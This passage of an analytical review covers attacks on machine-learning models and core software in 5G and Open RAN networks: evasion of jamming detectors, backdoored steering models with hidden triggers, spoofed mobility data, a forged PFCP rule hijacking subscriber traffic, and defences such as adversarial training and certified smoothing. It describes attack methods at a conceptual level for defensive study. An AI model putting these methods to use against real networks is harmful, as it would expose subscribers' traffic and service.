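Gajjar and colleagues measured the effect on a small network with real radios, including a base station, a connected device, a jammer and the open-source controller. Normally, the xApp detected the jammer and the base station adapted its transmission settings to the interference. Under attack, the xApp missed the jammer and the base station kept fixed settings. Throughput fell and more blocks of data arrived with errors. The researchers show this damage as curves, not as a single percentage. The tailored attack did much less harm because it was too slow.

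The power-saving rApp works on a longer cycle, but a precomputed pattern still helps an attacker target many cells, because tailoring changes to 500 inputs took almost 30 minutes. In tests on load data from a city's mobile network, the most successful precomputed pattern made the rApp issue the attacker's chosen command 69% of the time and some wrong command 90% of the time.

The researchers then ran the attack in a commercial emulator from the test-equipment company Keysight, with three wide-area cells and six smaller ones that add capacity. The attack switched off two of the smaller cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the wide-area cell covering the same area, and throughput dropped sharply. The result is similar to that of an attack on steering, since phones end up in an overloaded cell, even though the steering model may have worked perfectly.

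Two well-known defences, adversarial training and defensive distillation, did not stop the attack. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's probabilities to smooth the boundaries between its answers. Gajjar and colleagues measured the average change to a spectrogram needed for the attack to succeed. Distillation raised it by only 0.05 and adversarial training by 0.16, to about 0.35. The results for the power-saving rApp were similar, although distillation did better there against small changes.

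Adversarial training made the attack harder. But the defenders generated their training examples with the same clone the attacker used, and a real operator wouldn't know which clone to prepare for. It's also unclear whether an operator would notice changes as large as 0.35. Gajjar and colleagues leave the balance between stealth and damage to future work.

### Models that arrive with a hidden trigger

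A hostile app doesn't need permission to alter other apps' data if its own model makes the decisions. Training a reinforcement-learning model is expensive, so an operator may buy one from a vendor. The vendor, or someone who has tampered with the model's training, can give it a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. This kind of poisoning happens before the operator receives the model.

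In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) run some of their tests on a simulated Open RAN network, where a model assigns phones to cells and sets transmission power. They study triggers that can be sequences of actions over many steps. Ordinary testing is unlikely to produce such a sequence by chance, so the model can perform well in every trial the operator runs. Their search program found triggers much more often than earlier methods, but it can't guarantee finding a rare one.

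In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tried to disable the trigger without finding it. Their software learns from clean operation how measurements normally vary together, then removes everything else from new measurements before the xApp sees them. It neutralised backdoors planted by four different methods, but in those tests the researchers had confined the trigger to the part of the data that the software removes. The trigger increasingly got through as they made it more like normal variation, such as a drop in data rate together with a rise in errors. The xApp only chose between maintaining service and degrading it, so the results are more informative about the defence than about steering.

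### False movements and the temptation to retrain

NWDAF, the analytics function in the core network, can predict where a phone will go next so that the network can prepare the handover and reserve resources. In *Attacks Against Mobility Prediction in 5G Networks*, Al Atiiq, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attacked a model of this kind, which they built themselves because 3GPP specifies the function's interfaces but not its models. An Ericsson simulator generated five days of movements by 10,000 phones for each of three kinds of user, on a map of a real Indian operator's base stations. For office workers, the model predicted the next base station and the length of stay correctly 75% of the time.

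In the most effective attack, two devices in different places have copies of the same SIM identity and take turns connecting. To the network, they look like a single phone jumping back and forth, although neither device has moved. With 100 hostile devices, the model's average accuracy fell from 75% to 40%.

The model predicted honest users' movements as accurately as before. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 40% because the average included the hostile devices' movements, which the model predicted badly. Hostile devices made up only about 1% of the devices, but they must have produced at least 47% of all the movements counted to lower the average that far. They could do this because they jumped constantly between base stations, whereas an office worker's phone changes base station only a few times a day.

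Al Atiiq and colleagues classify this as an attack on a trained model, so the study doesn't demonstrate poisoning. Poisoning could follow if the operator took the lower average to mean that people's habits had changed and retrained the model on the new data. The researchers expect the retrained model to be much worse, but their accuracy figures are for the original model. An operator could avoid this by checking, before retraining, whether accuracy had fallen for long-standing customers.

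The operator could also remove the hostile data. A simple clustering method, which sorts records into groups by similarity, separated hostile devices from honest ones, partly because the hostile devices stayed connected for the same time at every stop. An attacker could vary these times, though longer stays would mean fewer false movements. A fixed rule might catch the crudest cases, because some of the false movements were physically impossible.

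### What access each attack needs

These attacks fall roughly into three levels of access, from the easiest to obtain to the hardest:

| Access | What the attacker can falsify | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A phone | The phone's own traffic, measurements and movements | Buy a subscription or infect other people's devices |
| A cell | The cell's reports and the phone measurements it passes on | Join a shared network as an operator or break into a base station |
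| An app on the controller | Potentially the measurements from every cell that the controller manages | Get a hostile app installed, compromise a vendor or exploit excessive permissions |

An attacker with more access can do more damage. Balakrishnan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they attacked the same model from different positions. Disturbing the measurements of 10 of the 50 phones lowered the coverage rate by 15%, and disturbing 20 lowered it by 22%, compared with the 48% loss from a compromised app. However, the phones in this test did not belong to the attacker, who used a jammer to disturb their measurements.

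There is less evidence for attacks on steering that use the attacker's own phones. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing risks to machine learning systems, describes a plausible scenario in which a group of hostile phones, such as a botnet, feeds manipulated service-quality data to a steering app, but it does not measure the harm. The mobility attack needed cloned SIM identities, which are harder to get than a subscription. When Al Atiiq and colleagues simulated an attacker who only carried a collection of phones around, accuracy hardly changed.

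Habler and colleagues treat an attacker's access separately from its knowledge. The owner of a dishonest cell can falsify its reports at will but doesn't normally see the controller's forecasts. An app that can only read the database can clone a model but can't alter the model's inputs. It could still pass what it learns to someone with a transmitter. Gajjar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an authorised subscriber to the controller's analytics passed what it learned to a jammer. The jammer then disrupted the network almost as well as one that transmitted constantly, while using much less energy.

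How much each level matters depends on how the operator runs its network. Sharing cells gives other companies the access that APATE requires, and buying apps makes the operator dependent on its vendors' security. An operator that owns all its cells and develops its own apps avoids both risks, but an attacker could still break into its equipment, and anyone with a phone or a transmitter could influence some of the measurements.

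## Attacks that change priority or routes without fooling a model

An attacker who has broken into an operator's network may have little reason to fool a model. A model's decision takes effect only when other equipment carries it out, and that equipment acts on messages sent over the network's internal links. An attacker who can send those messages can order the change directly, without building a substitute model or guessing which features the real one uses. This works even if the operator uses no machine learning.

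That is a strong argument for fixing ordinary security flaws before worrying about adversarial inputs, and some of the attacks on models support it. The attack that nearly halved the coverage rate in Balakrishnan and colleagues' simulation required a compromised app. Gajjar and colleagues' hostile app relied on a permission that the operator had granted by mistake. Fixing those two flaws would stop both attacks without any change to the models. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about machine learning in general. It argues that security staff have not made defences against adversarial inputs a priority because real attackers use simple tactics. Apruzzese takes attacks on 5G models seriously, having also led the slicing study.

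### A forged rule in the user plane function

*Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, starts with 22 known security issues in two open-source 5G cores. In all 22, one part of the core acted on a message from another part without making the proper checks. In 12 cases the software didn't check that the message was complete and well formed, in 8 that its contents made sense, and in 2 that enough resources were left. These missing checks mattered less when the core ran on physically isolated equipment, but operators are now moving their cores to cloud platforms, where a configuration mistake can expose an internal link to the internet.

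The researchers built a tool called iFinder to look for the same kinds of error in seven open-source cores, five for 5G and two for 4G. It found 84 new flaws in how the cores handle PFCP and a related protocol used mainly in 4G. Developers confirmed 83 of them and had patched 58 by the time the paper appeared. The UPF had 37 of the flaws, more than any other component.

In 59 of these 84 cases, the software mishandles a missing or malformed field or a shortage of resources. Such errors typically crash a component, which can cut off many subscribers but doesn't let the attacker choose where their data goes.

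The session hijack changes where a subscriber's data goes without fooling a model. The UPF follows the first rule on its list that matches a packet. Each rule has a priority, which determines its place in the list, and an identifier, which should be unique. The affected software never checks that the identifier is unique, so an attacker who can send PFCP messages to the UPF can add a forged rule with the same identifier as a subscriber's real rule but a higher priority. The UPF puts the forged rule first and sends the subscriber's outgoing data to the attacker instead of the internet. The same access would presumably let an attacker change how the network prioritises a flow, but Lin and colleagues demonstrated only the change of destination.

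The researchers first ran the whole attack in their own lab, on the open-source core OpenAirInterface. iFinder needs source code, which the makers of commercial cores don't publish, so the team tested two commercial cores by replaying attacks it had built for open-source ones. It ran these tests with a partner vendor, in the vendor's lab and under default settings. The hijack worked on both cores, and two crash attacks worked on one of them. The Hacker News names Dotouch as the vendor that has fixed the hijack. The other supplier, a major 5G carrier that the researchers do not name, was still working on a fix.

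Commercial cores may share this flaw because some build on open-source code. Lin raised that possibility in an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI tool found 84 flaws in 5G network software*, but called three working attacks "a small sample". That sample is enough to show that the problem extends beyond research software, but not how many operators have it.

Other flaws affect the part of the core that takes requests about routes. 5G lets an approved application ask the core to influence the path of its users' traffic, for example to send it to a nearby server. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44326* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, the core free5GC accepted such requests without valid credentials until version 4.2.2. NVD's *CVE-2026-40248 Detail* describes a related flaw. When free5GC received a certain kind of invalid request to create or overwrite a record for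 this feature, it returned an error but still carried out the request. Neither entry reports that anyone has used these flaws to reroute traffic.

### Moving a phone to the wrong slice

An attacker can also interfere before the core decides. Xu, Loscri and Rouvoy (2025), in *Integrity Under Siege*, studied a rogue base station that sits between a phone and the real network. When a phone registers, it can ask for a particular slice, and the base station relays the request. The rogue station replaces that slice with another that the subscriber is entitled to use, so the core receives what looks like a valid request and grants it.

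The researchers limited the broadband slice to 1,000 megabits per second, the slice for time-critical services to 200, and the slice for simple devices such as sensors to 50. Moving a phone from the broadband slice to the sensor slice cuts its available bandwidth by 95%. That figure depends on the limits the researchers chose, so it would differ on another network. By their measurements, latency would also rise by 150%.

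Moving many phones onto one slice at once would also harm the slice's legitimate users. The broadband slice could carry 40 video streams of 25 megabits per second each. When the rogue station forced 100 phones onto it, each received only about 10 megabits per second and the slice lost about 60% of packets. A misled steering model causes similar harm when it sends too many phones to one cell.

The attack can be hard to spot. In one test, the rogue station deleted the part of the request that named a specific slice, and the core assigned the default one. The core logged no error, because it normally assigns the default slice when a request names none. The phone couldn't detect the change either, because a preferred slice is sometimes unavailable for ordinary reasons.

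It is much less certain that an outsider could do this to a real phone. The phone protects its final request with a code computed from a secret key, and the core rejects a request whose code is wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that the operator has left these messages unencrypted, which the standard permits, and that the attacker can work out the key from values sent without encryption. The second assumption is doubtful because the key is calculated from other keys, which the SIM card and the operator derive from a shared secret, and the paper doesn't list those other keys among the values an attacker can observe. The experiment also used simulated phones and a simulated base station, connected to real open-source core software, so it is better evidence of what happens after a successful forgery than of how an attacker would achieve one.

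### What an attacker has to reach

The main objection to putting ordinary flaws first is that a subscriber normally can't exploit them. Anyone can pad a download, but the forwarding-rule hijack requires a path to the UPF's control link, and the slice attack requires the key and a transmitter near the victim.

Severity ratings partly reflect how much access an attacker needs. NVD's *CVE-2026-8233 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry for the hijack flaw in Dotouch's product, lists a score of 2.1 out of 10 from the vulnerability database VulDB. VulDB assumes that the attack is complex and that the attacker is on an adjacent network and already has some privileges. It also assumes little harm to confidentiality, which seems inconsistent with an attack that delivers a subscriber's outgoing data to a stranger. The Hacker News gives the same flaw a score of 4.6. The missing credential check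 in free5GC is rated 9.4, on the assumption that an attacker can reach the software over a network and needs no privileges. None of these scores measures how often operators leave the relevant link exposed.

Some evidence suggests that operators expose internal links. In *Invade the Walled Garden*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues scanned the public internet in March 2023 for equipment that answered messages in GTP, the family of tunnelling protocols that mobile networks use to carry subscribers' data. They found about 749,000 such hosts in 162 countries. One operator confirmed that the hosts belonged to its mobile network and fixed the problem, but another said that some of its hosts were ordinary routers with the port open by default, and a third traced its hosts to a Wi-Fi network. The scan didn't look for PFCP, so it doesn't show how many operators are open to the hijack.

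An attacker with a valid SIM may also be able to attack from a phone. The phone's data travels to the UPF through a tunnel, and the attacker can hide control messages inside that data. If the UPF unpacks these messages and forwards them without checking their source, other parts of the core may treat them as internal. Lin and colleagues found this method feasible in five of the seven open-source cores, but they demonstrated the hijack itself from an exposed internal link, not from a phone.

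*The 5G Titanic* (Shaik and Jaschek, 2025) tested the phone route with real smartphones on six cores, including two commercial ones, and found more than 80% of the cores vulnerable. It also describes how an attacker could use this route to register their own base station with the core. The core would then give that station the keys for a victim's connection, and the station could send the victim's traffic straight to the internet, bypassing the operator's UPF.

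These tests took place in a lab, with standard settings and no custom firewalls, and the researchers knew the core's internal addresses in advance. They also had to guess identifiers, which took seconds on some cores, took hours on others and was impractical on the rest. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, already classes such nested packets as fraudulent and recommends firewalls against them. Operators that follow this advice may have blocked this attack, but on other networks a subscriber might gain much more access than is usually assumed.

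### Cheaper searches for attackers and defenders

iFinder's three AI agents found the 84 flaws. The first looks for places where the code uses part of a message without checking it. The second reads 3GPP's specifications to find out whether an earlier step in the exchange already included the check. The third writes an attack, runs it against a test network, reads the logs and tries again, up to five times.

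iFinder found 15 of the 22 known flaws, and three-quarters of its reports were correct. The same language model found only 8 when it had the error patterns but not the rest of the process, and 28% of its reports were correct. In iFinder's false reports, the attack did crash the software, but by triggering a different flaw from the one reported. A run took about 12 minutes per core on average. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, an old model by the end of 2026, so a similar tool could probably do better now.

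Fuzzing, which means sending a program many malformed inputs and watching for failures, can find flaws in bulk without language models. The Hacker News' *RANsacked* (2025) reports that an earlier team used it to find 119 flaws in 4G and 5G software. But fuzzers usually detect a flaw by the crash it causes, and the hijack causes no crash because the UPF is correctly following a rule that it should never have accepted. Agents that can read both the code and the specification have a better chance of finding such errors.

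Attackers can use the same methods. Lin and colleagues warn that their approach makes it easier to find similar flaws in other protocols, and they are releasing iFinder but withholding working attacks for the new flaws. A vendor with a closed product has some advantage because it can search source code that outsiders can't see, but the replayed attacks show that this advantage is limited.

Repairs haven't become cheaper at the same rate. Three of the seven projects had fixed nothing, and they contained 23 of the 25 confirmed flaws that remained unpatched. Lin told Help Net Security that OpenAirInterface, which has two of those projects, had not responded to the reports, and that the third, eUPF, had said fixes would depend on its development resources. The agents' work also has to be checked, and the Nanyang team reviewed and reproduced every finding by hand before reporting it, which made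 the reports easier for developers to trust. A patch protects subscribers only after their operator installs it. An attacker needs just one unpatched flaw on a link they can reach, so for now cheaper searches probably help attackers most where maintainers are short of time.

### What the patches leave in place

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compare their attacks with attacks on machine learning models. The comparison depends on what each kind of repair would achieve.

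Lin and colleagues recommend that components authenticate each other, reject duplicate identifiers and refuse requests gracefully when resources run out, and that operators separate parts of the network that have no need to communicate. Xu and colleagues want operators to encrypt registration messages and limit which slices each base station can serve. Operators can also monitor for forged PFCP messages. Even if an operator did all of this perfectly, a subscriber could still pad a download until a classifier labelled it a call. The core would then issue a genuine rule with a unique identifier, and the UPF would correctly follow it and give the download priority. Authentication also wouldn't stop a cell from sending false reports, as in the APATE attack, because it proves which cell sent a report but not that the report is true.

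Hardening the model would not stop the hijack, even if the classifier never made a mistake, because the forged rule reaches the UPF without going through the classifier.

An operator with a limited budget should probably start with the ordinary flaws. The hijack has worked on commercial products, whereas classifiers that set priority have no publicly known use in live 5G networks. The repairs are also better defined, because software can check with certainty whether an identifier is already in use, but not whether a stream of small encrypted packets is really a phone call. Defending models will deserve more of the budget if operators let them make more decisions about priority and routes, especially using inputs that subscribers or other companies control.

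## The case for testing and hardening the model before use

An operator that lets a model set priorities or steer phones can test the model by attacking it before subscribers depend on it. If an attack works, the operator can change the model's training or inputs so that adversarial inputs mislead it less often, which is called hardening, and then test it again. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend doing this before deployment. Waiting until after deployment is risky because an app that acts a hundred times a second can make thousands of wrong decisions before anyone notices.

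The protection from testing and hardening the model depends on whether the tests resemble real attacks and on how much everyday performance the operator gives up.

### What a valid test needs

A badly designed test can make a sound model look weak, and the operator may then harden it against attacks that nobody can carry out. The conditions that Apruzzese and colleagues set for altering recorded traffic work as a checklist for any robustness test:

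- The attacker could really make the change. A phone can send more bytes, but it can't choose the address that the network assigns to it.
- The tester updates every value that depends on the change. If a packet grows by 100 bytes, the flow's byte count, its average packet size and the packet's checksum all change too.
- The altered traffic stays within the protocol's limits. Their example is a TCP packet, which they say must carry between 0 and 1,500 bytes of data.

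A test measures the wrong threat if it changes the data in ways an attacker couldn't. For example, if the values don't match or a packet is too long, the network's own software would reject the data before it reached the model.

The test starts from raw traffic recordings. The tester alters some of them and runs the altered and unaltered traffic through the same software that computes the model's features. The tester then trains the model on one part of the unaltered data, measures its normal performance on another part, and attacks it with the altered traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues repeat the test at several attack strengths.

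*Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020), an early study of attacks on traffic classifiers, adapted defences from image recognition and found them ineffective against its attack on live traffic because they ignored the constraints on traffic features. Adding a packet changes the packet count, the byte count and the gaps between packets all at once, whereas a pixel can be changed without affecting its neighbours.

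A hardened model also has to do its normal job. Apruzzese and colleagues measure the cost with a trade-off ratio:

T = P(original model) / P(hardened model)

P is any measure of performance, such as accuracy, on the same unattacked data. A ratio of 1 means that hardening did not reduce performance, and 1.01 means that the original model was about 1% better on ordinary traffic. The ratio measures only the performance lost to hardening, so a defence that does nothing would also score 1. The tester still has to attack the hardened model to find out how well the defence works.

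### A model that hardening protected

The best result for this approach in Apruzzese and colleagues' paper concerns channel quality. A phone regularly reports the quality of its radio connection to the base station, which adjusts its transmissions to match. These reports take up airtime and may be out of date on arrival, so other researchers have proposed predicting the next one from measurements that the base station receives more often. Apruzzese and colleagues rebuilt such a predictor, a random forest, using synthetic 5G data published in 2020, and it was right 95% of the time.

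A phone measures its own signal strength, so its owner can falsify the reading. In tests, replacing the reading with random values from the dataset made the predictor much less accurate. Changing only the number of packets or only the number of bytes had no effect at any of seven attack strengths, but changing both together did. Oddly, the effect was larger at low strengths, so a tester who had tried only the strongest version of that attack would have underestimated it.

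The researchers then tried two defences, adversarial training and feature removal. In feature removal, the operator deletes the inputs that an attacker can change, then trains a new model on the remaining data. A phone can still send a false signal strength, but the new model doesn't use it. Adversarial training protected the predictor against every attack in the study, and feature removal made the attacks completely ineffective. The trade-off ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.01, so any loss in performance was about 1% at most.

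Removing features did little harm to performance here because the remaining inputs must have carried much of the same information. That won't always be true. Restricting Wu and colleagues' traffic classifier to packet directions, for example, had a trade-off ratio of 2.3. In another of Apruzzese and colleagues' studies, the model predicted channel quality from the phone's last 30 reports and had no other input. One false report a minute, about 1% of the data, caused errors that built up over ten minutes, because each false value affected many later predictions. The researchers found no obvious defence that would leave normal performance intact.

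The researchers trained the predictor on the same kinds of attack they later used against it, and removed the same features they attacked. An operator who guesses wrong about the attack could accept the same 1% penalty and get much less protection.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training starts with an ordinary trained model. The operator searches for inputs that mislead it, labels them correctly, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. For the padded download described earlier, the operator would add many padded downloads labelled "download". The new model will have weak points of its own, so the operator can repeat the process.

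Jin and Apostolaki used their attack program, PANTS, for adversarial training. This made network classifiers 52.7% more robust without making them less accurate, and the improvement extended to attackers that the training had not covered. That is encouraging because an operator can't know in advance who will attack. One likely reason for the result is that PANTS checks its examples against what real packets can do, so the model isn't trained on impossible traffic.

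Other results are less encouraging. In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis*, all four models tested kept an average F1 score above 0.84 under attack after training on altered traffic, but the training used the same kinds of alteration as the test. *RepTC* (2026) tested classifiers small enough for edge devices by inserting 5% to 30% extra bytes. Training on altered traffic helped considerably, especially against random bytes, but the classifiers then did worse on normal traffic, so operators shouldn't assume that a 1% loss is standard.

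Defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's probabilities, has weaker support. For example, the second model might learn that a flow is 70% likely to be a download and 30% likely to be a call, whereas ordinary training would give it only the label "download".

In Apruzzese and colleagues' slicing study, distillation did not stop the attacks. They report a trade-off ratio of 0.97 and describe it as a slight gain in accuracy, but that can't be right, because dividing the original model's accuracy of 0.99 by 0.97 gives 1.02, and accuracy can't exceed 1. The ratio would make sense for the F1 score, which would have risen from 0.81 to about 0.84. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, cite an Open RAN experiment in which distillation kept accuracy above 90%. However, Gajjar and colleagues' attack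 got past both distillation and adversarial training. An operator would have to test distillation on its own model before relying on it.

Sometimes the simplest defence is to use a different kind of model. Apruzzese and colleagues compared a random forest with a neural network at recognising how a radio signal encodes its data. The random forest was more accurate on normal signals (82% against 72%), and the attacks generally harmed it less, although strong enough random noise defeated both models.

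### What a certificate guarantees

Attacking a model can reveal inputs that mislead it, but can't show that no others exist. Certified robustness is an attempt to cover every change within stated limits, including those that nobody has tried. A common method is randomised smoothing, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, adapted to network traffic. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a flow's features, x, and makes many copies, adding random noise ε to each.
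2. The original model f classifies every copy. The most common answer becomes the answer of a new, smoothed model g, so g(x) is the class c for which f(x + ε) = c most often.
3. The software classifies a larger batch of noisy copies and makes a cautious estimate, p, of the share that get this answer.
4. From p and the noise, it calculates how far x could move before another answer might become the most common. The certificate covers everything within that distance.

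For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, the safe distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations. The first rule in the earlier worked example gave priority to flows with a mean packet size below 600 bytes. Suppose the operator smooths it with noise that has a standard deviation of 400 bytes. For a download with a mean of 1,400 bytes, about 97.7% of the noisy copies stay above 600. That share corresponds to 2 standard deviations, so the safe distance is 2 × 400 = 800 bytes.

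The certificate is correct, because changing the mean by less than 800 bytes cannot get this download priority. But the junk packets in the earlier example lowered the mean by 893 bytes, so the attack still works. More noise wouldn't help, since the rule's threshold really is only 800 bytes away.

A certificate assumes a limit on the size of the attacker's change, which a real attacker doesn't have to respect. Apruzzese and colleagues left certified defences out of their study partly for this reason. An operator could choose limits beyond which an attack is no longer worthwhile for the attacker, or catch larger changes another way, such as with an anomaly detector.

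Traffic needs its own form of smoothing because its features have different units. The same amount of noise might be trivial for a byte count and enormous for a duration in seconds. BARS therefore learns how much noise to add to each feature. Wang and colleagues tested it on three systems, none of which assigns priority: an intrusion detector, a detector of unfamiliar kinds of traffic, and a classifier of malicious traffic. BARS gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods on all three, and took 99% less time on average than methods that account for every possible input.

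An attacker can also pad, delay and add packets in the same flow. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that certificates for one type of input are insufficient when an attacker can combine continuous and discrete changes. Yan and colleagues designed CertTA for such combined attacks on network traffic. It adds noise that imitates padding, delay and dummy packets together. In tests on six models and two datasets, it gave considerably stronger guarantees than earlier methods against three categories of attack.

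According to *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the noise used in randomized smoothing has to match what the attacker controls, and the model has to stay accurate when it sees that noise. Training on noisy examples raised certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right with a guarantee, from 14–57% to 68–100% on two sets of traffic. Without further training, certified accuracy on a new kind of traffic was close to chance. An operator therefore couldn't assume that the guarantee for a classifier trained on another company's network would carry over to its own network.

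Even within its limits, a certificate holds only with high probability. AIhub's *generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains that this is because the software can't try infinitely many noisy copies. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer won't change, not that the answer is right. If the model already mistakes a download for a call, the certificate applies to that wrong answer. Because the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, the operator has to classify many noisy copies of each flow, which may take too long for urgent traffic.

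### When the protection is worth its price

Sanon, Sant and Schotten, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, doubt that most organisations should adopt robust models. They use a calculation from earlier research, in which a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are adversarial. If the model gets every adversarial input wrong, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%. A robust model is worth using only if its accuracy stays at or above that figure.

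The channel-quality predictor falls almost exactly on this line. Its accuracy was also 95%, and a trade-off ratio of 1.01 lowers that to about 94.06%. If the hardened model did equally well on normal and attacked inputs, hardening would offset this loss once about 1% of inputs were adversarial. For Wu and colleagues' classifier that used only packet directions, which had a ratio of 2.3, hardening would offset the loss only if attacks made up more than half of all traffic.

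This assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, which Sanon and colleagues recognise is often wrong. A download that takes airtime from emergency calls does more harm than a download the model accidentally puts in too low a class. If each successful attack were ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point for the channel-quality predictor would fall to about 0.1%.

Nobody has published the share of adversarial inputs on a live network, but 1% is plausible for a priority classifier. The self-interested app developer that Jin and Apostolaki describe could shape the traffic of every user of a popular app, and one app can easily account for 1% of traffic. A dishonest cell attacking traffic steering could also affect a large share of the reports from one area.

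Sanon and colleagues also estimate that a robust model can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to develop as an ordinary one. Their starting figure comes from research on modern deep learning, so it's a poor guide to the cost of making random forests robust. Apruzzese and colleagues studied random forests, which an operator could retrain many times at little cost. The estimate may be more relevant to large transformer classifiers.

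The paper's main advice, to defend first against feasible attacks, is sensible. However, all five attack methods it rates as realistic require full knowledge of the model. It rates them so highly mainly because the computation is fast and needs few resources. If an operator keeps its model private, obtaining the model is probably the hard part for an attacker.

### Searching for conditions that break traffic steering

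A steering policy can also fail without an attacker, for instance when a crowd gathers or a neighbouring cell goes down. Natanzi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Fuzzing for Vulnerability Assessment of 5G Traffic Steering Algorithms*, searched for such conditions automatically. Their fuzzing varies the state of the network, such as where the phones are and how busy each cell is, without altering packets or falsifying reports.

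The search begins with 40 random network configurations. A simulator runs a steering policy in each one and scores the result on three objectives:

- Instability, measured by how much the number of handovers varies over time.
- Poor service, measured as 1 / (r + ε), where r is the data rate that 95% of phones exceed and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
- Unfairness, measured as 1 − J. Jain's fairness index, J, is (Σu)² / (N × Σu²) for N phones with data rates u. It equals 1 when every phone gets the same rate.

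The program keeps the configurations that harm the network most on the three objectives, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats this for 25 generations. It keeps a varied set, which avoids the need to weigh unfairness against instability. A configuration counts as a failure if r falls below 10 megabits per second, J falls below 0.7 or phones change cells more than three times a minute. J is 0.7, for example, if 28 of 40 phones share the capacity equally and the other 12 get nothing.

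Natanzi and colleagues tested five policies in a simulated network of seven cells and 40 phones. They compared fuzzing with fixed test scenarios, using 300 runs of each method. The second-to-last row of the table shows combined results for two policies, calculated by subtraction from the paper's totals.

| Policy | Failures found by fuzzing | Failures found by fixed tests | Critical failures, fuzzing | Critical failures, fixed tests |
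|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard handover rule | 1,791 | 913 | 3 | 0 |
| Weighted formula (signal, load and data rate) | 1,539 | 895 | 87 | 0 |
| Learning policy | 2,348 | 2,481 | 106 | 189 |
| Load-based rule and random choice, together | 2,529 | 1,823 | 4 | 0 |
| All five | 8,207 | 6,112 | 200 | 189 |

Fuzzing found 34% more failures than fixed tests, a difference far too large to be chance. The gap in critical failures, 200 against 189, is much less certain. Comparing the averages gave p = 0.373, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Comparing the runs by rank gave p = 0.002, and Natanzi and colleagues prefer this test because most runs found no critical failures while a few found many. A note on one of their charts puts fixed tests ahead, 92 to 54, with no explanation of the difference.

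Fixed tests found critical failures only in the learning policy, where they found more than fuzzing did. They missed all 87 that fuzzing found in the weighted formula. An operator would do well to run both, as the paper's discussion also suggests.

In tests by Natanzi and colleagues, the learning policy failed more often than the standard handover rule, with 4,829 failures against 2,704 across fixed tests and fuzzing combined, and 295 critical failures against 3. They nevertheless conclude that rule-based policies are more fragile than learning ones under adversarial conditions, because fuzzing found 96% more failures than the fixed tests for the handover rule and slightly fewer for the learning policy. That difference mostly reflects how few failures the fixed tests had found in the handover rule. The learning policy was already failing so often in the fixed tests that fuzzing had less room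 to find more.

Concluding that learned steering is unsafe would be just as hasty. The learned policy was a simple one that looks up the value of each choice in a table. The researchers also loosened the definition of a critical failure to more than three phones bouncing between cells, which gave them enough cases to compare. Choosing cells at random produced at most 4 critical failures, so it is doubtful that the measure captures what an operator would care about most. Still, nothing in the study supports replacing the handover rule with a learned policy to improve robustness.

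### The risks that adversarial training leaves

An operator can't test for everything, so it needs a way to decide what to test first. *FRAME* gives each type of attack a score out of 10. The score combines how feasible the attack is for a particular attacker, how often similar attacks have succeeded in published research and how much harm a successful attack would do. People who work on the system fill in a questionnaire, and the rest is automatic.

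For an Open RAN steering app facing a group of hostile phones, the five highest scores were:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Poisoning that plants a hidden trigger | 7.0 |
| Poisoning that makes steering worse in general | 6.4 |
| Evasion by trying inputs and watching the decisions | 5.5 |
| Evasion prepared on a substitute model | 5.4 |
| Inputs that make the model run slowly | 3.4 |

The system's owners agreed with the ranking, and three experts gave it full marks. This is weaker support than it seems, because the experts reviewed FRAME's answers instead of producing their own ranking for comparison. More than half of the papers used for FRAME's success rates concern computer vision. The third attack also depends on hostile phones being able to learn from the system's decisions, which Apruzzese and colleagues think is very hard in a real network.

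FRAME shows how to update a score after adversarial training by multiplying it by the share of attacks that still succeed. It applies this only to a system that ranks product reviews, where 30% of attacks still succeeded after training, so the top evasion score fell from 5.98 to 1.80. Scores for attacks on privacy and speed did not change. If the steering app got the same benefit, its two evasion scores would fall below 2, but its two poisoning scores, already the highest, would not change.

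Poisoning needs a different defence. Losada and colleagues tested one that divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' votes, so that one poisoned example can affect only one vote. With 15 parts and up to 15% of the data poisoned, fewer than 1% of the attacker's targets were misclassified. This rose to 28% when 40% of the data was poisoned. Accuracy stayed at around 80%.

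The voting argument can't explain the result because there were too many poisoned examples. Even 5% of the 50,000 training examples is 2,500, enough to put bad data in all 15 parts. Each model must have tolerated a small share of bad data by itself, and it might not do so against a different attack. The study also used a standard collection of small images, not network data.

The study's main purpose was to measure energy use. Training with 500 parts used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of more than 10%. This compares two settings of the same defence, so it doesn't show how much energy the defence adds compared with having none. The larger setting was a bad choice anyway, since accuracy fell to about 50%. A 2,000-watt kettle uses 200 watt-hours in six minutes, so the difference hardly matters for a model that an operator trains centrally once a month. It would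 matter more if thousands of sites each trained their own. The time that 15 models need for every decision may be a bigger obstacle for an xApp, but Losada and colleagues did not measure it.

### What testing cannot show

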